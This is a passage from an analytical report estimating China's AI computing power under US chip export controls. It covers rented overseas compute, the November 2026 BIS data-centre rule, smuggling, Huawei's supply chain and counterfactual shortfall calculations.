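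The real number must be lower, because data centres also store files, stream video and run ordinary business software. If AI took up half of the Chinese share, the maximum would be 250,000.

Measured in H100-equivalents, the maximum is higher with newer chips. A Blackwell chip in a full rack needs about 2.0 kilowatts on the same basis, so the 700 megawatts could run about 350,000 of them, with the computing power of 790,000 H100s. If half the capacity was for AI, the maximum would fall to about 395,000 H100-equivalents.

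ChinaTalk's figure of one million would therefore require a lot of rented computing power outside Malaysia, even if Chinese customers in Malaysia used mostly Blackwells. That is possible, since ChinaTalk's estimate also covers Indonesia, Japan, Europe and the United States. But the ceiling makes a figure near King's 670,000 more plausible than one near the top of ChinaTalk's range. The 50% share is the least reliable number in the calculation because it is an informal industry estimate.

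### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how much computing power a data centre can provide to Chinese companies. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s, the limit is

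12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758.

Five racks with 72 B200s each are enough to exceed the threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company import more than twice that threshold, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The rule anticipates several ways around the limit:

- BIS adds together linked data centres that share work over a network, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings.
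- The limit includes computing power used by a non-Chinese customer that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company.
- A data centre that starts to serve Chinese customers after it has received its chips needs permission for the change, even if another company imported them.
- The supplier must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

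A Chinese company could still rent a little under 758 H100s' worth of computing power from each of many separate data centres. Replacing ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster this way would take 108 data centres, each with no other large Chinese customer. This might work for running finished models, because different sites can handle different users' requests. It would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connected sites would count as one data centre.

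A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption doesn't cover the 12 million TPP limit, so an American cloud company in Johor can import chips without a licence but can't offer a large cluster to ByteDance.

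The United Arab Emirates keeps the arrangement of July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The limit on serving Chinese customers applies worldwide, so approved Emirati companies must follow it too.

An exception lets data centres provide any amount of computing power for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content for users, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. TikTok's video feed and an online shop's suggestions seem to qualify. The exception doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so ByteDance can't use the same servers for a chatbot.

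The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. Tan had warned that blocking rentals only in other countries would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says some are already exploring access to American and European sites through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties. Industry insiders quoted in the report expect such arrangements to be risky and large enough clusters to be hard to find.

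**The 90-day deadline** applies to data centre operators that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. The law firms' summaries limit the deadline to operators with such customers, though some press reports apply it to every operator in the region. The rule doesn't define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift, and questions whether the agency has legal authority for every part of the rule.

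### The first effects

Nvidia halted server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries within about a week, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. The halt goes further than the rule, which allows shipments under licence. An executive at a cloud company complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) cites a source who called the halt a stopgap until the government explains the process. It also reports that American-owned operators appear to be exempt.

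Lenders also reacted quickly. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's project, and ByteDance may withdraw from it. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified four loans, worth $7.8 billion in total, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. None of the four borrowers had reported a cancelled deal. *No Permit, No Chips* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that shares in Malaysia's YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia partner, fell 10.4% after news of the halt.

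Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule left everyone in China with less advanced computing power and would probably affect the training schedule for its next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some of its plans for data centres abroad. These statements are good evidence that rented chips mattered to both companies, though executives have reasons to blame outside events for delays.

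The evidence so far concerns new deliveries and new loans. Chips already running in Johor on 18 November could still be serving Chinese users in December, so a sharp fall in server shipments would not mean an equal fall in rented computing power. Chinese AI companies had also tried to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Like stockpiled chips, any early contracts would make the drop in new business larger than the rule's lasting effect.

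### Does rented computing count as access?

A chip rented abroad can train a model as well as one in Shenzhen. The chips in a training run exchange data mainly with others in the same data centre, so their distance from the engineer hardly matters. A signal can travel the roughly 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen to Johor and back through optical fibre in about 30 milliseconds. ChinaTalk argues that the delay over long distances probably rules out large-scale training, but the reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asia are stronger evidence than this theoretical objection.

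Other limits are more convincing. Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad may prevent companies from using some of their data in Malaysia. Tan notes that a military still needs physical chips for autonomous weapons and some battlefield decisions. Tan also argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. That is a fair point about small customers, but it doesn't apply to ByteDance, whose planned cluster was 16 times as large.

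The more important difference is that the US government can end a rental. Suppose a Chinese company began renting a cluster in August 2025 and loses it in February 2027. It will have had 18 months of computing, or 30% of what it might have got by owning the same chips for five years. Even after losing access, the company would keep any models it had trained.

Some American officials may also have valued the chance to learn about Chinese customers' work through American cloud companies. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from these companies about foreigners abroad, and Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer third countries partly for that reason. Because the law applies to American cloud companies, the intelligence argument is much weaker for clusters run by local companies such as Aolani than for Oracle's cluster in Johor. Cloud companies also generally say that they do not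 monitor what their customers run.

Rented chips should count in full towards the computing power that Chinese companies had in 2025 and 2026, but not as a secure part of their future supply. It is less certain how much of the rental was redirected by the controls, because companies such as ByteDance would have needed some servers near their South-East Asian users anyway. If, for example, half of 670,000 H100-equivalents would have been abroad without the controls, the controls redirected the other 335,000, but nobody has measured the actual share. The clearest evidence that the redirected share was well above zero is that Chinese laboratories went to Malaysia and Indonesia for Blackwell chips they could not buy at home.

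## How much AI computing would China have had without the controls?

At the end of 2025, China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power within its borders, including smuggled chips. Without the controls, it might have had 3 to 5 million. That range assumes China would have kept a share of world supply close to its share of Nvidia's earlier sales. On that assumption, smuggling filled between a sixth and just over a third of the shortfall. The estimate of 3 to 5 million may be too high, because American companies were already pulling ahead before the controls began and have since invested several times as much as Chinese ones.

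### Chips inside China

The totals from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI seem to be a million apart, but the two groups nearly agree about chips inside China.

| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.37 million | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.66 million |
| **Total inside China** | **1.8 million** | **1.9 million** |
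| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | Not counted |
| **Overall total** | **2.8 million** | **1.9 million** |

ChinaTalk attributes 460,000 H100-equivalents to legal imports and 904,000 to Chinese chipmakers. The legal imports were nearly two million chips, but most were H20s, which are less powerful than H100s. Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 million follows from its statement that the nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents on its list equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

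Most of the difference between the overall totals comes from rented chips, which only ChinaTalk includes. ChinaTalk also counts ten Chinese chipmakers, while Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database tracks only Huawei. The other nine, led by Alibaba's T-Head, add about 204,000 H100-equivalents. Without them, ChinaTalk's figure for legal and Chinese-made chips falls to 1.16 million, close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's data also begin in 2022, so they miss the A100s that Nvidia sold in China before then. But Epoch AI has a higher estimate for smuggling, mainly because it assumes smugglers moved more of the powerful Blackwell chips.

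The near-agreement on chips inside China is only modest evidence that the figure is right, because ChinaTalk takes its numbers for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch AI. An official Chinese figure is more independent. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second, so if officials counted 16-bit operations, the total was

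1,590,000 × 1,000 ÷ 989 = about 1.6 million H100s.

If they counted 8-bit operations, it was only half that.

In a second article, ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing power China needs to train and run its models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This is weak confirmation, because it depends on ChinaTalk's assumption that companies use 20% of their chips' capacity. Assuming 25% would lower the total to 2.2 million, and assuming 15% would raise it to 3.7 million.

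China's total has grown quickly since then. In October 2026, ServerNews reported an IFP estimate that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them through foreign cloud companies. That leaves 3.6 million inside China, nearly double the total at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips number about 1.2 million and make up a fifth of China's supply, which implies a higher total of around 6 million.

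Graphics cards account for some of the growth. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia cards normally used for gaming and design and used them for AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. These cards fall just under the limits in the export rules. If each had a TPP of almost 4,800, a million of them would add about 300,000 H100-equivalents. They may also explain part of the $7 billion Nvidia earned from Chinese customers in May–July 2026 on products other than Hopper chips.

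### Where Huawei's chips came from

Huawei accounted for more than three-quarters of the Chinese computing power in ChinaTalk's count, with 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 newer 910C chips. But the most important part of many of these chips came from Taiwan.

Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, reports that TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of US controls. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. Heim estimates that the three million dies had the combined computing power of about a million H100s. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the number of dies at over 2.9 million.

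A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the chips in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC had supplied enough for all of them, even if Huawei lost many in packaging. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC also made some, so the exact split is unknown. The TSMC supply was a form of redirection, because Huawei used an intermediary to get dies that TSMC could not lawfully make for it. Estimates of smuggled chips leave these dies out, and counting every Ascend chip as Chinese-made understates how much China's supply depended on evading the controls.

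By late 2025, high-bandwidth memory was limiting Huawei's output more than dies were. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of this memory from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing memory controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. In 2026, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips used Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

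The US Commerce Department's forecast of China's AI chip production in 2025 was probably much too low. In June of that year, it said China would make 200,000 chips, according to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei alone to ship 805,000. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

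Chip counts also overstate Huawei's strength. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, whereas its specifications imply 77%. At 60%, the 650,000 910Cs would be equivalent to 390,000 H100s rather than 499,000. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

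Market shares based on the number of chips have the same problem. According to IDC, Chinese makers supplied 41% of the four million AI chips shipped in China in 2025 and Nvidia supplied 55%, or 2.2 million. Nvidia sold only about 1.5 million H20s in China before the April 2025 restriction, so the 2.2 million must include many other products, perhaps weaker graphics cards or chips that arrived unofficially.

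Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as much as China had from legal imports and Chinese-made chips combined at the end of 2025.

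### When did China fall behind?

If the controls caused China's shortage, China's AI computing capacity should have fallen relative to that of the United States after each rule. Data tables from de Soyres and colleagues allow a rough test. They give the total capacity of the AI supercomputers and clusters that Epoch AI knows about, in quintillions (billions of billions) of operations per second.

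| Month | China | United States | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 27.2 | 26.2 | 1.04 |
| October 2022 | 43.8 | 74.5 | 0.59 |
| October 2023 | 54.0 | 163.8 | 0.33 |
| July 2024 | 216.1 | 368.8 | 0.59 |
| December 2024 | 349.1 | 919.2 | 0.38 |
| July 2025 | 359.0 | 1,401.2 | 0.26 |

More than half of the fall from 1.04 to 0.26 came before the first AI chip rule. In April and May 2022, known American capacity rose from 29.3 to 65.7. A few large machines could account for that increase, so the early figures are weak evidence of the trend.

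The ratio fell again between the first two rules, but the controls probably weren't the cause, since Chinese companies could still buy A800s and H800s. Known Chinese capacity rose 23% over that year, while American capacity more than doubled. After the much stricter rule of October 2023, China's capacity quadrupled in nine months and the ratio returned to 0.59. Companies may have been installing chips they had bought before the rule.

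The last figure is the least reliable. China's known capacity rose by only 3% between December 2024 and July 2025, and the table has no Chinese figures for the months in between. Chinese companies are unlikely to have almost stopped building clusters, so researchers probably failed to verify new ones. The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, and de Soyres and colleagues describe the Chinese figures as lower bounds. In July 2025, the known Chinese clusters had about 363,000 H100-equivalents, around a fifth of China's total at the end of that year.

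Estimates based on chip sales cover much more of the market. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Including smuggled chips would raise the share to about 9%. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to China.

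The United States received 60% to 63% of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data. The share began to rise in 2025, when the US government restricted the H20 chip, but American spending on data centres was also rising fast, and the increase may have come at the expense of countries other than China.

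### A counterfactual for the end of 2025

A simple calculation can illustrate how much computing power China may have missed out on:

shortfall = world total × China's assumed share − China's legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China would otherwise have had 20% of it, the shortfall before smuggling was

20 million × 0.20 − 1.2 million = 2.8 million.

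| China's assumed share without controls | China's total without controls | Shortfall | Part filled by 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | 37% | 1.1 million |
| 20% | 4.0 million | 2.8 million | 24% | 2.1 million |
| 25% | 5.0 million | 3.8 million | 17% | 3.1 million |

The two higher shares come from Nvidia's accounts. McGuire says China provided 20–25% of the company's revenue before the controls, and China accounted for 19% of its data-centre sales in the first year after them. The 15% case allows for the possibility that the AI boom would have been weaker in China than in the United States whatever the export rules.

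The results depend heavily on how many chips were smuggled. If China would have had a 20% share without the controls, Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would fill between 10% and 57% of the shortfall. Adding 670,000 chips rented abroad to Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling would leave 1.5 million missing, although Chinese companies would have rented some of that capacity even without the controls.

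For smuggling alone to have filled the whole gap, China's share without controls would have had to be just

(1.2 million + 0.66 million) ÷ 20 million = 9.3%.

The argument that the controls only redirected the trade therefore holds only if China would have had a very small share of AI computing without them, or if smuggling far exceeded Epoch AI's central estimate.

The calculation treats a share of Nvidia's revenue as a share of world computing power, though the older revenue included gaming chips. It also covers all the controls, including those on TSMC's work for Huawei, on chipmaking machines and on memory. Dropping only the ban on chip sales would have had a different effect.

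The calculation also assumes that the world total would have stayed at 20 million H100-equivalents, so every extra chip for China would have come out of another country's supply. That assumption is reasonable for 2026, when chip production limited how fast companies could build data centres, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). In earlier years, manufacturers might have responded to Chinese orders by making more chips. If the rest of the world had kept its 18.1 million H100-equivalents, a 20% share for China would have been 4.5 million and the shortfall 3.3 million.

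### Prices, orders and idle chips

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that smuggling did not meet demand. In July 2026, Expansión cited a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled in recent months.

Tighter enforcement may have contributed to that rise. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But AI chips were scarce and getting more expensive worldwide, so the controls probably did not cause the whole increase.

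Estimating the number of missing chips from the price premium requires a guess about how buyers respond to prices. If their total spending stays the same, doubling the price halves the number of chips they buy. Chinese buyers who paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price would therefore have bought 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power without the premium. Applying this ratio to all 1.86 million H100-equivalents inside China gives 2.8 to 3.7 million, or 14–19% of the world total, which fits the lower half of the counterfactual range better than the upper half. This is only a rough check, because many Chinese companies bought legal chips at other prices and part of the premium compensates smugglers for their risk.

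Chinese companies' orders are more direct evidence of unmet demand. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a November 2026 disclosure by the US House of Representatives, reported by ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have provided almost as much computing power as all of China's legal imports and Chinese-made chips had by the end of 2025. The two companies may have asked for more than they expected to receive.

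Chinese developers also say they are short of chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper from December 2025. But Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive has said Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the US restrictions. That claim deserves some scepticism, because Huawei sells chips and because, according to Patel and colleagues, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

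The best evidence against a general shortage is that some Chinese data centres had chips to spare in early 2025. ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* cites projected or reported investment for 2024 of about 242 billion yuan. State telecommunications companies and local governments accounted for 46% of it, which is part of the explanation for the surplus. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also describes China's allocation of AI chips as inefficient, but finds that the controls limited developers' computing power. A few hundred idle chips in a provincial data centre are of little use to a company that needs tens of thousands in one place. China could therefore have had a surplus and a shortage at the same time, though better allocation would have eased the shortage without any change in US policy.

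### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Beijing also restricted chip sales. After the United States reopened H20 sales in July 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The Tom's Hardware article *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Beijing told AI companies to hold off on buying the H200 when it became available, but later made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It also reports that officials often ignored unofficial imports.

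Beijing kept limiting purchases after Washington approved the H200. This is more consistent with 80,000 Hours' explanation that Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry than with McGuire's that it wanted access to better chips. McGuire's explanation was plausible in December 2025, when he argued that Beijing was refusing H20s to win that access.

These limits explain little of the shortfall at the end of 2025, because they came late. Even if Nvidia had sold $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter, the top of its forecast, China would have gained only about 61,000 H100-equivalents.

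Beijing played a much larger role in limiting China's chip imports in 2026. By October, Nvidia had sold China at most about 120,000 H200s, while IFP estimated that the US cap would allow at least 787,000. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described H200 deliveries as highly uncertain and forecast that Chinese designs would take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market that year. Beijing's policy could therefore account for several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that China did not get, though Beijing might not have adopted that policy if Washington had never restricted the chips.

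### Lower investment in China

Chinese companies also spend far less on data centres than American ones. Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The Chinese companies' share of the combined total is 12%. If China's share of computing power without the controls had also been 12%, it would have had 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and smuggling would have filled 55% of the shortfall.

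McGuire thinks the controls explain most of this difference, since companies that cannot buy advanced chips have less reason to build data centres for them. If so, the 12% figure is too low. It also leaves out spending by state telecommunications companies and local governments.

Weaker demand would probably also have limited China's AI computing. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. More chips might have helped them attract more customers, but low prices and freely available models also hold down their revenue. China's share without the controls therefore seems more likely to have been 15–20% than 25%.

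### Did the controls help Huawei?

The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Nvidia says it once had 95% of the Chinese market. Without the restrictions, many of Huawei's customers would probably have stayed with Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that popular models have begun to run on Chinese chips, which are also starting to be used in training. It also links the chip shortage to more efficient models, a benefit to China that chip counts don't measure.

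The counterfactual already attributes this growth to the controls, because it subtracts every Chinese-made chip from the shortfall. If Huawei would have sold no AI chips without the controls, then in the 20% case the controls deprived China of 3.5 million H100-equivalents of other chips, and Huawei replaced 0.7 million of them.

Other controls limited Huawei's chip production by restricting its supply of memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough memory, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascend chips in 2025 instead of 805,000. If the extra 370,000 were 910Cs, they would have added as much computing power as about 280,000 H100s. For 2026, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs with unlimited memory, but only about 300,000 without foreign memory.

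That forecast left out other ways to get memory, which Huawei has since used. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.
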